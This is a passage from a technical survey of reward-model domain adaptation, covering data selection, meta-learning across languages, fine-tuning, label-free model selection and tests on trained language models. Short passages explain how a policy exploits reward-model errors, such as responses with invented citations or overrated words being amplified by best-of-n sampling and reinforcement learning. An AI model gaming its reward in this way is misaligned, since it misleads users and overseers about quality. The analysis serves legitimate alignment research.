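Driss and colleagues also prove three results for a simpler problem. They replace the reward model with linear regression and the learned weights with an ideal selector, which tries every source subset of a given size and keeps the one that gives the lowest target loss. They compare this selector with a method that fits the source data and then fine-tunes on the target examples, which are too few to identify the right model alone.

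In the first theorem, about half of the source labels are slightly wrong in a way that makes an irrelevant feature look useful. More source data does not remove this bias, and fine-tuning on a few target examples cannot fully undo it. The ideal selector can pick correctly labelled examples, so its error falls to zero as the source dataset grows. The error after fine-tuning stays above a fixed minimum. The guaranteed minimum is only about 0.00006 for a label bias of 0.1 and four target examples, though the actual error may be larger.

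The second theorem concerns labels that are extremely wrong. One such label is enough to greatly increase the target loss, so the selector avoids them all whenever there are enough clean examples. If each of 1,000 source examples has a 50% chance of being corrupted and the selector keeps 400, the probability that it fails is at most about two in a billion.

Selecting source examples can help even when every label is correct, according to the third theorem. The regression model makes an unavoidable error, and a suitable choice of examples can move that error onto a feature that hardly varies in the target domain. But if both relevant features vary equally in the target domain, no selection does better than using all the source data, at least in the limit of a large dataset.

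These results support the idea that a few target labels can be more useful for choosing source data than for fine-tuning. They give little evidence of how close the practical method comes to the best weights. There are more than $10^{290}$ ways to choose 400 examples out of 1,000, and the practical method takes a limited number of gradient steps through a neural network rather than comparing them all.

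### Meta-learning a starting point

Meta-learning looks for a model that adapts to a new domain in a few training steps. The best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting parameters $\phi$ that give a low loss after one step of training in each source domain $\tau$:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\mathcal{L}_\tau\big(\phi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_\tau(\phi)\big)\Big]$$

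Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Pooled training minimises the loss before the step. The two objectives can give very different starting points. For example, suppose a model has one parameter $\phi$, its loss is $\tfrac12\phi^2$ in one language and $2(\phi-1)^2$ in another, and the step size is 0.2. The second language has steeper gradients, so one step takes the model most of the way to that language's optimum.

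| Method | Starting point | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MAML | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

MAML starts closer to the optimum for the language the model learns slowly, because the model can adapt to the other language faster. First-order MAML is an approximation that takes less compute because it ignores how the starting point affects the gradient used in the adaptation step.

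Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) applied first-order MAML to reward models in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, with each language as a domain. They trained on 16,000 preference pairs in each of four Romance languages from Okapi, a multilingual dataset derived from a single English set of instructions. They then adapted the reward model with 100 pairs in a new language. One baseline learned from the 100 pairs alone. A multitask baseline used the same multilingual data as MAML, but without the inner step.

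In Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, the meta-learned reward models were consistently more accurate during adaptation than models trained on the 100 pairs alone. Lin and colleagues do not describe a similar accuracy comparison with the multitask models, but they did compare all three methods by using the reward models to train a 270-million-parameter language model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's responses beat the untrained model's, averaged over three runs.

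| Target language | 100 pairs alone | Multitask | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 49.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 |
| Catalan | 50.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Romanian | 60.3 | 63.4 | 85.2 |
| Arabic | 50.7 | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| Slovak | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
| Indonesian | 48.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 |

MAML had the highest average in every language, but its lead over the multitask method ranged from 0.3 points in Catalan to almost 38 in Indonesian. The Arabic figures for these two methods have standard errors of more than 6 points. Distance from the Romance languages doesn't explain this variation well, since the gain was large in Romanian and very small in Slovak.

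These win rates are indirect evidence about the reward models. The judge was a reward model trained on the full preference dataset. The MAML pipeline also used meta-learning in the language model's initial supervised training, so the adapted reward model may account for only part of the gain over the 100-pair baseline.

MAML's advantage over multitask training shrinks when target labels are plentiful. With 40,000 French pairs, multitask training won 74.9% of comparisons and MAML 72.3%, although MAML stayed ahead in Catalan and Romanian. For a reward model with 7.1 billion parameters, meta-training took 10 hours on one GPU and multitask training took 8. Adapting to 100 pairs took another 15 minutes. The extra time is small enough that MAML seems worth trying when a developer has many source languages and very few target labels.

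Lin and colleagues also tested a DPO version. When they adapted the language model to French with 100 pairs, meta-training on Romance languages gave about the same win rate as meta-training on either of two groups of unrelated languages. Their theory for linear reward models may explain this, since its bound on the distance between the learned and ideal starting points depends on how much the languages' gradients differ, not on linguistic distance. But their results on faster adaptation concern DPO, and the advantage over multitask training holds only when the languages' best solutions are arranged in certain ways.

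*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) describes an earlier method that needs no preference labels from the target domain. The reward model in effect learned to weight a language model's training data. In each round, the language model trained on answers from one source domain, with more weight on answers that the reward model scored highly. Jia then used labelled pairs to check whether the language model had come to favour the preferred answers, and updated the reward model accordingly.

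For a new domain, Jia's method needs only prompts and example answers. He tested it on 22 held-out domains: four kinds of Amazon review and 18 Reddit forums. On the forums, GPT-4 rated the method's answers above the highly voted human ones about 67% of the time on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pooled reward model, also given the target domain's answers, reached about 60%.

### Fine-tuning a general reward model

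A simpler approach is to train a general reward model and then fine-tune it on the target labels. Cheng, Xie and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), using four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They asked ChatGPT to answer about 13,000 questions as a researcher, a manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In each domain, they treated the answer from the matching role as better than the answers from the other roles and the question's original answer.

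This design produces a strong preference shift because the same answers change rank from one domain to the next. It is also artificial, and a reward model could succeed by recognising the poet's style without learning what readers of poetry want. The target set was not small either, with four comparisons per question in each domain.

The general model, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, was first trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference pairs, which raised average accuracy in the four domains from 77.9% to 83.1%. The table shows how fine-tuning changed accuracy (%) on general data. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, and GPT-4-LLM contains GPT-4's ratings of answers from several language models.

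| Model | Own domain | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | – | 73.0 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| Academia | 80.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 87.8 |
| Business | 78.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 86.8 |
| Entertainment | 88.3 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Literature and art | 84.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 89.1 |

Most losses were small, but the entertainment model lost 8.7 points on WebGPT and 13.0 on GPT-4-LLM. Another model, trained to prefer the original answers over ChatGPT's, fell from 90.8% to 33.1% accuracy on GPT-4-LLM. This is well below chance, so fine-tuning had reversed many of the model's earlier preferences.

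Cheng and colleagues recommend two remedies. The first adds WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM to the general training data. This worked well on GPT-4-LLM, where the entertainment model lost only 0.4 points, but the model still lost 4.7 points on WebGPT, and average accuracy in the special domains fell by 0.9 points. The second adds a small text loss during fine-tuning, like the one Yang and colleagues later used. Cheng and colleagues report that it preserved general ability much better, but their final accuracies hardly support this. Averaged over the four domains, it improved accuracy on the helpful and harmless pairs by only about 0.1 points and lowered accuracy on GPT-4-LLM by 0.8 points.

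## Comparisons of configuration choices

Most adaptation methods have several settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the share of target data. Researchers have compared different values for only a few of these settings. For many others, they report only the value they used, which shows that it can work but not that it is better than another.

### The mix of source and target data

Wu and Choudhury varied the mix of labelled source data and unlabelled target data for DIAL, their method that uses a critic to align embeddings. They kept the total amount of data fixed and tested the transfer from English to Korean legal advice. Accuracy peaked when about 40% of the data came from the target domain.

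They had expected a peak because both kinds of data reduce sampling error. Learning the preferences from $N_S$ source examples leaves an error that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N_S}$. Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples adds an error for each domain. With unknown constants $a$ and $b$, the total is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N_S}} + b\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_S}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_T}}\right)$$

Source examples appear in both terms, so the best mix always contains at least as much source data as target data. If $t$ is the target share of a fixed total, the sum is smallest when

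$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^{2/3}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the best target share is 39%, very close to the measured peak. This is weak confirmation, because other values of $a$ and $b$ could put the optimum anywhere between 0 and 50%. The square-root rate for the Wasserstein distance is also doubtful in 2,048 dimensions, as explained earlier.

The exact share of target data probably doesn't matter much. With equal constants, an even split raises the total error by only 2% over the best mix, but 80% target data raises it by 34%.

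A fixed total counts a labelled pair and an unlabelled response equally, which is reasonable if computing time is the limit but not if the developer pays annotators. If a labelled pair cost ten times as much as an unlabelled response, the best target share under the same formula would be about 75%.

### Unlabelled data against labelled data

On the same Korean transfer, Wu and Choudhury increased the amount of target data and compared DIAL, which used no target labels, with an oracle trained on both source and target labels. The oracle performed clearly better with less target data, but DIAL caught up as the amount increased. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the oracle's performance levelled off while the extra text kept improving DIAL's alignment.

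Korean legal advice is one of the transfers where DIAL came closest to this oracle, with an accuracy of 0.68 against the oracle's 0.69. On Thai legal advice, DIAL scored 0.66 and the oracle 0.72. Over all nine combinations of forum and language, DIAL averaged 0.661 and the oracle 0.679.

The oracle may also have stopped improving early because its Korean labels repeated the Reddit votes it had already been trained on in English. Labels from Korean annotators might have improved it for longer.

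### Settings that keep DIAL stable

The table lists DIAL's main settings and the evidence for each, including two changes meant to keep its adversarial training stable.

| Setting | Value | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the alignment term | 0.01 | None |
| Weight on the gradient penalty | 1.0 | None |
| Critic steps per language model step | 3 | None |
| LoRA rank | 64 | None |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, or 0.00001 in the ten-pair test | The lower rate helped stability |
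| Weight decay | None, or 0.01 on noisy text | Weight decay helped stability |

The alignment weight sets how much the gap between the domains counts relative to the preference loss. With a weight of 0.01, a gap of 10 adds 0.1 to the objective, compared with a preference loss of 0.69 for a model that guesses at random. The three critic steps let the critic adjust after each change to the embeddings. A higher LoRA rank lets fine-tuning change the language model more.

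Wu and Choudhury report no sweep over the alignment weight, the number of critic steps, the rank or the base model. A developer who moves DIAL to another language model therefore has no evidence on whether the same values will work. The alignment weight seems especially likely to need changing, because the size of the gap depends on the scale of the embeddings.

The researchers report no accuracy figures for the two changes made for stability. They found that weight decay did not improve the source-only model on noisy text, so DIAL's advantage there doesn't come from the baseline lacking a helpful setting. They describe no such check for the lower learning rate in the ten-pair test. When they used DIAL during reinforcement learning, they halved the learning rates every five epochs to reduce instability, and the same schedule did not help ordinary training.

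### How strongly to preserve pretrained features

The evidence on regularisation is better. Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR, their penalty on changes to a model's hidden states, at three strengths and in two places. The middle-layer version averages the penalty over two layers, halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. The table gives accuracies in percent for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3.

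| Penalty | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Final layer, 0.01 | 76.61 | 58.21 | 70.22 |
| Final layer, 0.001 | 76.72 | 60.06 | 70.58 |
| Final layer, 0.0001 | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Middle layers, 0.0001 | 76.17 | 57.38 | 72.11 |

Every version beat plain training on all three datasets, and the weakest final-layer penalty, 0.0001, worked better than the stronger ones. No lower value was tested, so the best strength could be below 0.0001.

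The wrong penalty strength can reduce accuracy. When a Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was 63.46% without a penalty, 60.55% with a penalty of 0.01 and 65.22% with 0.0001. When it trained on HelpSteer3 instead, both penalties lowered its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, from 59.39% to 54.31% at 0.01 and 56.82% at 0.0001.

Anchoring the final layer gave higher accuracy than anchoring the middle layers in eight of nine comparisons across three combinations of model and source. The largest advantage, shown in the table, was 3.77 points on Anthropic Helpful. The other seven were below 1.5 points, which is about the standard error of a single accuracy. One Qwen accuracy on HelpSteer3 is 70.49% in the ablations but 69.73% in the main results, so small differences there are weak evidence.

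Le and colleagues also measured how far training moved the hidden states from those of the pretrained model. The strongest penalty moved them least, but the weakest gave the best accuracy, so some movement is useful. In another test, they froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear layer to HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, this layer reached 59.95% accuracy with ANCHOR's hidden states and 55.06% with those from plain training. ANCHOR's hidden states therefore contained more usable information about preferences, and its advantage did not come only from a better reward head.

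Simpler constraints on training had opposite effects on the two model families. Compared with plain training on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 2.34 points but lowered the Qwen student's by 3.13. Reducing the LoRA rank from 16 to 8 raised accuracy by 1.40 points for Llama and lowered it by 3.68 for Qwen. A rank chosen for one model may therefore not suit another, which is another reason for caution about DIAL's untested rank of 64.

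Moving the trained weights back towards their pretrained values undoes part of the training, and the results were sensitive to how far the weights were moved. Keeping 75% of the change from training improved the Llama student's transfer to both targets, but keeping only 50% left it 17.2 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3.

### How to divide the target labels

Driss and colleagues got their lowest test losses by using 250 STEM pairs to guide the data weights and training on the remaining STEM pairs and 33,000 Arena pairs. This beat both training on all the STEM pairs and using all of them as guides, at budgets of a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their 6,796 STEM pairs. The 250 guiding pairs were about 15% of the smallest budget and less than 4% of the largest.

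One likely reason is that the two uses complement each other. The reward model learns directly from the STEM pairs in its training data, and the guiding pairs can raise the weights of those pairs and of similar Arena pairs. If all the STEM pairs guide the weights, the training data contain only Arena pairs, which may not cover everything the target requires.

The comparison suggests that a developer can set aside a few hundred labels for this purpose without losing much training data. It doesn't show that 250 is the best number, because the researchers tried no other split.

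### How often to update the data weights

To save time, Driss and colleagues divided most training runs into 10 or 20 segments and updated the data weights after each segment, instead of once per run.

With 30,000 source pairs and a batch size of 128, one pass through the data takes 234 steps. The researchers compared updating after a full pass with updating after every step, and report that segments of about one step made the method significantly worse. They think this may partly explain why earlier work on data weighting had disappointing results.

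A single step can be misleading. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and should be 1 for the target. Source example A pulls the parameter towards 1 and source example B pulls it towards 3, each with a force proportional to the remaining distance.

| | Effect of more weight on A | Effect of more weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| After one small step from 0 | Helps | Helps three times as much |
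| After full training with equal weights, at 2 | Helps | Harms |

After one step, the parameter is still below its target of 1, so B's stronger pull looks more useful, and an update based on that step would raise B's weight most. After full training, B has pushed the parameter past the target, so an update based on the finished model would lower B's weight.

### Choosing settings without target labels

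All these comparisons used labelled target data to find which setting worked best. A developer doing unsupervised adaptation has no such labels but still has to choose a penalty, a learning rate and a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training).

Using the obvious substitute, accuracy on held-out source data, can go wrong. In one example, Le and colleagues tested a penalty on changes to the model's weights at three strengths, again with the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. The table gives the student's gains over its teacher, in percentage points.

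| Strength | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 |
| 0.0001 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| 0.00001 | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |

Choosing the strength by source accuracy would favour 0.0001, which is the best setting for UltraFeedback and the worst for Anthropic Helpful. The differences in source accuracy are also too small to be reliable. No single strength is best for both targets, so even a perfect measurement of source accuracy could not select the best strength for each.

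Researchers on domain adaptation have proposed scores that need no target labels. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, describe several of them:

- Importance weighting measures accuracy on source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble the target.
- Prediction entropy measures how undecided the model is on target examples.
- Soft neighbourhood density measures how tightly target examples cluster.
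- Circular validation, also called reverse validation, uses the adapted model to label the target, adapts back to the source and checks the result against the original source labels.

In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that the existing criteria were not very effective and proposed the density score. They reasoned that a good model should place target examples of the same class close together.

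Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared three label-free scores with true target accuracy on image classification, using 1.36 million measurements from training runs. None of the scores correlated well with accuracy, and the density score seemed to be inversely related to it. They mainly found that choosing models with these scores lowered accuracy by far more than the adaptation methods differed from one another.

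The differences between methods were smaller than previously reported. In papers from 2021, new methods beat an early domain-classifier method by an average of 15.7 points on the most favourable task in Office31, a standard image dataset. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned all the methods using target labels, the largest lead over that early method on any Office31 task was 5.6 points.

Later studies found similar problems. Lalou and colleagues tested mostly simpler adaptation methods on images, text, tables and biomedical data, and found that models selected without target labels did clearly worse than models selected with them. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that even the best label-free selection scores often picked checkpoints that did worse than a model without adaptation.

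*A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023), however, reports metrics that agreed closely with target accuracy in most cases. Settings found automatically with these metrics beat manually tuned settings for four popular methods. But a developer without target labels can't tell whether the metrics will agree with accuracy on a new transfer.

### Why the scores could fail for reward models

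These tests concerned ordinary prediction tasks, and reward models may be harder to check. Suppose a reward model gives a response in the target domain a 90% chance of being preferred over another. If every score difference changed sign, that chance would become 10%. The prediction entropy would be the same, but every pair the model had ranked correctly would now be ranked incorrectly.

Importance weighting uses real labels, but like the reweighting method described earlier, it needs source examples that resemble the target, and English answers don't resemble Korean ones. It also assumes that both domains share one standard of preference.

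Reverse validation can give a perfect score to a model that gets every target point wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' example, described earlier, shifting two sets of points on top of each other reverses every predicted target label. Adapting back by the opposite shift carries those wrong labels to the source, where they match the true labels exactly.

Several models can be combined instead of choosing one. In *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023) train models with different settings and compute a weighted sum of their outputs. With enough data, the error on the target domain is at most twice that of the best possible combination. The method beat two importance-weighting scores on all their datasets.

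The guarantee would be weak for a typical reward model, even if it carried over to misranked pairs. If the best combination misranked 30% of target pairs, the guaranteed limit on misranked pairs would be 60%, which is worse than guessing. The guarantee also assumes input shift, so it does not apply when the target annotators have a different standard.

### How the studies chose their models

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy, but this uses target labels in a method that is supposed to work without them. The practice has been common. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers, 35 of which had official code, and found that 30 of those 35 used the full set of target labels to select models in their code. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) noted that the published results for all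 its comparison methods were their best target accuracies according to the labels.

The three reward-model studies handled selection differently.

| Study | Choice of checkpoint | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Choudhury (DIAL) | No rule stated | Mostly fixed, with changes for stability |
| Le and colleagues (ANCHOR) | Final checkpoint after three epochs | Penalty strength chosen on HelpSteer3 validation data, then fixed |
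| Driss and colleagues (data weights) | Lowest loss on 100 labelled target pairs | Listed for each experiment |

Le and colleagues have the cleanest procedure for a method without target data. They chose the penalty strength on one source dataset and kept it for every other dataset and both model families. Driss and colleagues used target labels, which their method requires anyway. They gave every method the same 100 pairs for choosing checkpoints and kept those pairs separate from the test set.

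The missing rule for checkpoint selection could matter for DIAL. Three passes over 20,000 source pairs, with four per batch, take about 15,000 steps, so evaluating every 1,000 steps gives about 15 checkpoints to choose from. If each measured accuracy had an independent random error of 1.5 points, the best of 15 equally good checkpoints would look about 2.6 points better than it was. The real inflation would be smaller, because checkpoints tested on the same pairs share much of their error. Selecting the baselines' checkpoints in the same way would inflate their accuracy too, but a method whose accuracy fluctuates more during training would benefit more. DIAL's average gain in the translation tests was 4.0 points, so selection could account for part of it but probably not all.

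Musgrave and colleagues argue that a developer who has any target labels should train on them instead of saving them for selection. That makes sense for a handful of labels, but Driss and colleagues had thousands, and setting aside 100 still left them nearly all of their labels for training.

A set of 100 pairs supports only coarse choices, even when two checkpoints are tested on the same pairs. If the checkpoints rank the responses differently on 10 of the 100 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points. With 1,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be about 1 point.

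## Tests on the language models trained with the reward

The purpose of a reward model is to train a language model, so the most relevant test is whether that language model gives better responses. Many of the experiments described so far measure only pairwise accuracy or loss, which are easier to obtain but can be misleading.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

Pairwise accuracy weights every held-out pair equally, but training the language model favours the responses with the highest scores, including those the reward model overrates.

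Suppose 1% of a language model's responses contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores these responses above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. If each test pair consists of two responses drawn at random, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one response with an invented citation, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. The developer then uses best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one. With 64 responses, the chance that at least one has an invented citation is $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%, so the reward model picks a response with an invented citation for nearly half of the prompts.

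Reinforcement learning can amplify the error even more. It usually maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and responses with invented citations score 0.5 higher than the rest, which all score the same, the odds of a response with invented citations rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The share of such responses grows from 1% to 60%.

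Other errors do little harm. A reward model that confuses bad responses with very bad ones loses accuracy, but best-of-n sampling still picks the best response if the model gives it the highest score.

Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to the performance of the language model trained with it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), researchers trained language models with rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and judged the results with separate, highly accurate models. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can produce different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites such findings as a reason not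 to judge reward models by accuracy alone. A gain of a few points in accuracy may therefore not improve the language model, though these findings don't make low accuracy desirable.

### Realigning the reward model during training

Wu and Choudhury tested their idea of treating the language model's latest responses during reinforcement learning as a target domain. They used DIAL to update the reward model without new labels:

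1. Train a reward model on the original preference pairs.
2. Train the language model against it for one epoch of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Have the language model write one response to each training prompt.
4. Align the reward model's embeddings of these responses with those of the original data, while continuing to train it on the original preferences.
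5. Return to step 2.

They tested this on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of borderline requests that a model should either answer or refuse. A question about how to "kill" a Python process, for example, sounds violent but is harmless. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for 20 epochs, with three random seeds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each response as complying or refusing, and a response counted as correct if this matched the dataset's label.

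The language model improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on a held-out evaluation set. Wu and Choudhury show these results as curves and give no figures for the size of the improvement.

Only the runs with DIAL halved the learning rates every five epochs. This schedule did not help the baseline, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Extra training may also have contributed, because DIAL's reward model kept learning from the original preferences after each round, while the baseline's stopped after one epoch. A run with the extra training but no critic would have shown how much the alignment contributed. The researchers say the reward model had converged in that first epoch, which makes extra training a less likely explanation.

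Alignment may also become less suitable as the language model improves. The share of the model's responses that are good could rise well above one half, which is the share in the original pairs. As explained earlier, such a mismatch causes errors even when alignment is perfect. DIAL's small alignment weight may have limited this problem, but a longer run or a larger weight could make it worse.

The test also checks only whether the model complies or refuses, so a response that agrees to help with a harmless request and then gives poor advice would count as correct.

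### Reusing a reward model in another language

In an earlier study, *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in one language and used it, without any adaptation, to improve a language model in another. For summarisation, they used human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they used preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian.

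People who described themselves as native or advanced speakers then compared the new summaries with those the same language model wrote before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the new summaries won.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 |
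| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 |

Every reward model helped, and in both languages four of the five foreign reward models beat the native one. Each win rate comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3 points, so the individual differences could be due to chance. The foreign models in a column are also all measured against the same native result, so a low native result would make them all look better.

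A larger test by Wu and colleagues supports the pattern. They used PaLM-2-L, a large language model, to judge summaries chosen by best-of-64 sampling. Foreign reward models beat the native one in 17 of 30 cases, although four of the 30 gave win rates slightly below 50%. The English reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, by 3.7 to 7.1 points. Part of this advantage may come from its training data, which had at least 60% more rated summaries than any other model's.

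Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in a different language from the language model's is harder to exploit. For example, if a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish language model can raise its score by using them more often. An English reward model may overrate certain English words, but a Spanish language model rarely writes those.

The researchers offer some indirect evidence. The reward models' scores were slightly easier to predict from word counts alone when the models judged their own language ($R^2$ of 0.65, compared with 0.63 for foreign languages). Using the original reward model also gave a higher average win rate (58.8%) than translating its training data and training a new one (57.5%). Both differences are small, and translation errors could explain the second.

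Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on pooled German and English ratings. It averaged a win rate of 63.4% across the six languages, only slightly above the 63.2% for English alone and well above the 59.4% for German alone.

These experiments suggest that people rate summaries by similar standards in all six languages. DIAL's translation tests could not address this because they used translated votes, whereas the ratings here were of summaries in each language. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer on tasks that depend on culture, and they tested only languages with relatively plentiful data.

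*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) later found a similar limit with implicit reward models. Preferences learned in English improved responses in most other languages without new labels, but the benefit depended heavily on how well the model already handled the language.

### When accuracy predicts usefulness

Wu and colleagues measured both the reward models' accuracy and the win rates. For summarisation, the rankings of reward models by accuracy and by win rate were only weakly correlated, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.1 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). The native reward model was the most accurate in five of the six languages, but with best-of-64 sampling it gave the highest win rate only in English.

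The German reward model classified 71.0% of German summaries correctly, compared with 62.2% for the English one. But with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the summaries chosen by the German model won only 52.3% of their comparisons, while those chosen by the English model won 56.4%.

Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. The summarisation data label each summary as good or bad, so accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, whereas best-of-64 sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks summaries of the same article.

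The dialogue data contain preference pairs, so accuracy there does not depend on a threshold. Accuracy also predicted usefulness much better there. Comparing the three reward models in pairs for each of the three target languages gives nine comparisons, and accuracy and the PaLM-2-L win rate favored the same model in eight of them. In the ninth, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.7 points on 135 Russian pairs. This agreement is limited evidence, because the Russian reward model had far fewer training pairs than the others and was the worst by both measures in all three languages.

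Which reward model does better also depends on the judge. For English dialogue, the Spanish reward model had a higher win rate than the English one with human judges, 71.4% against 67.6%, but the English one did better when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 was the judge. The human figures come from only 100 comparisons each, so chance could explain the disagreement.

### Five ways of training on preferences

The training method also affects how well preferences carry over. Karouzos and colleagues compared five methods. PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) use a separate reward model, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the language model directly on labelled responses. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, while ORPO combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred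 responses.

The table shows how often, in percent, an AI judge preferred the trained Llama model's summaries to human-written ones. Reddit is the source domain and news is the target. The teacher is a larger language model that wrote new summaries of the news articles.

| Initial fine-tuning | Preference training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | None | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Reddit | PPO on Reddit | 44.30 | 59.69 |
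| Reddit | GRPO on Reddit | 62.57 | 58.78 |
| Reddit | DPO on Reddit | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Teacher's news summaries | None | 95.70 | 83.37 |
| Teacher's news summaries | DPO on teacher's news pairs | 95.79 | 78.50 |

DPO's win rate is 31.78 points lower on news than on Reddit, while GRPO's is only 3.79 points lower. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that DPO adapts too closely to the source domain. But DPO's gap is larger because it does much better on Reddit, and the two methods are less than a point apart on news. A developer who cares only about news therefore has little reason to prefer either.

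Fine-tuning on human-written news summaries helped less than using the teacher's summaries. It raised the win rate on news from 36.07% to 54.90% before any preference training. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences raised the win rate to 56.82%, slightly below the rate with Reddit data alone. With a round of fine-tuning on Reddit summaries between these two steps, it rose to 65.56%.

### Labels from a stronger model

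The most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling, which treats a stronger model's responses as better than the human ones. The stronger model, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, wrote three responses to each target prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues used them without checking each pair. In a sample of 200 pairs, an AI judge chose the Llama response over the human one 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking questions. The same judge produced the win rates, so any bias it has towards AI-written text would affect both results.

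Most of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's responses rather than from preference training. Fine-tuning on them alone gave a win rate of 83.37% on news, compared with 78.50% when DPO followed and 80.19% with GRPO and a reward model trained on the teacher's pairs. The method also worked with a tenth of the pseudo-labelled set, where fine-tuning alone reached 83.68% and DPO 77.08%.

The second transfer was from AskEngineers to AskCulinary, two Reddit forums with similar question-and-answer formats. Karouzos and colleagues used two versions of the AI judge. The standard version assessed only helpfulness, while the cooking version also checked whether answers sounded like a professional cook and avoided engineering jargon. The table gives the percentage of cooking answers that each version preferred to the human answers.

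| Initial fine-tuning | DPO training | Standard judge | Cooking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Engineering | 61.45 | 57.62 |
| Both forums | Engineering | 58.80 | 60.94 |
| Cooking | Engineering | 64.69 | 61.92 |
| Teacher's cooking answers | Teacher's cooking pairs | 75.52 | 79.00 |

The original Llama model already had a win rate of 61.37% with the standard judge, so the engineering data made almost no difference by that measure. The cooking judge gave the engineering-trained model a lower win rate. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, that model mostly discussed dripping fat, smoke and the risk of fire. A general judge can miss a shift like this in what readers want. But the researchers wrote the cooking judge's standard, and the forum's users may not share it.

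Human judgements moderately support the standard judge. On 60 comparisons from each forum, it agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking.

A teacher can also supply a new standard. Karouzos and colleagues tested transfer from cybercrime prompts to violence prompts, and instructed the teacher to decline harmful requests. On the violence prompts, GRPO scored 39.5% for safety with a source-trained reward model and 95.6% with pseudo-labels. The source-trained reward model also did poorly on cybercrime, at 43.9%, so poor transfer was not the main cause of its weakness.

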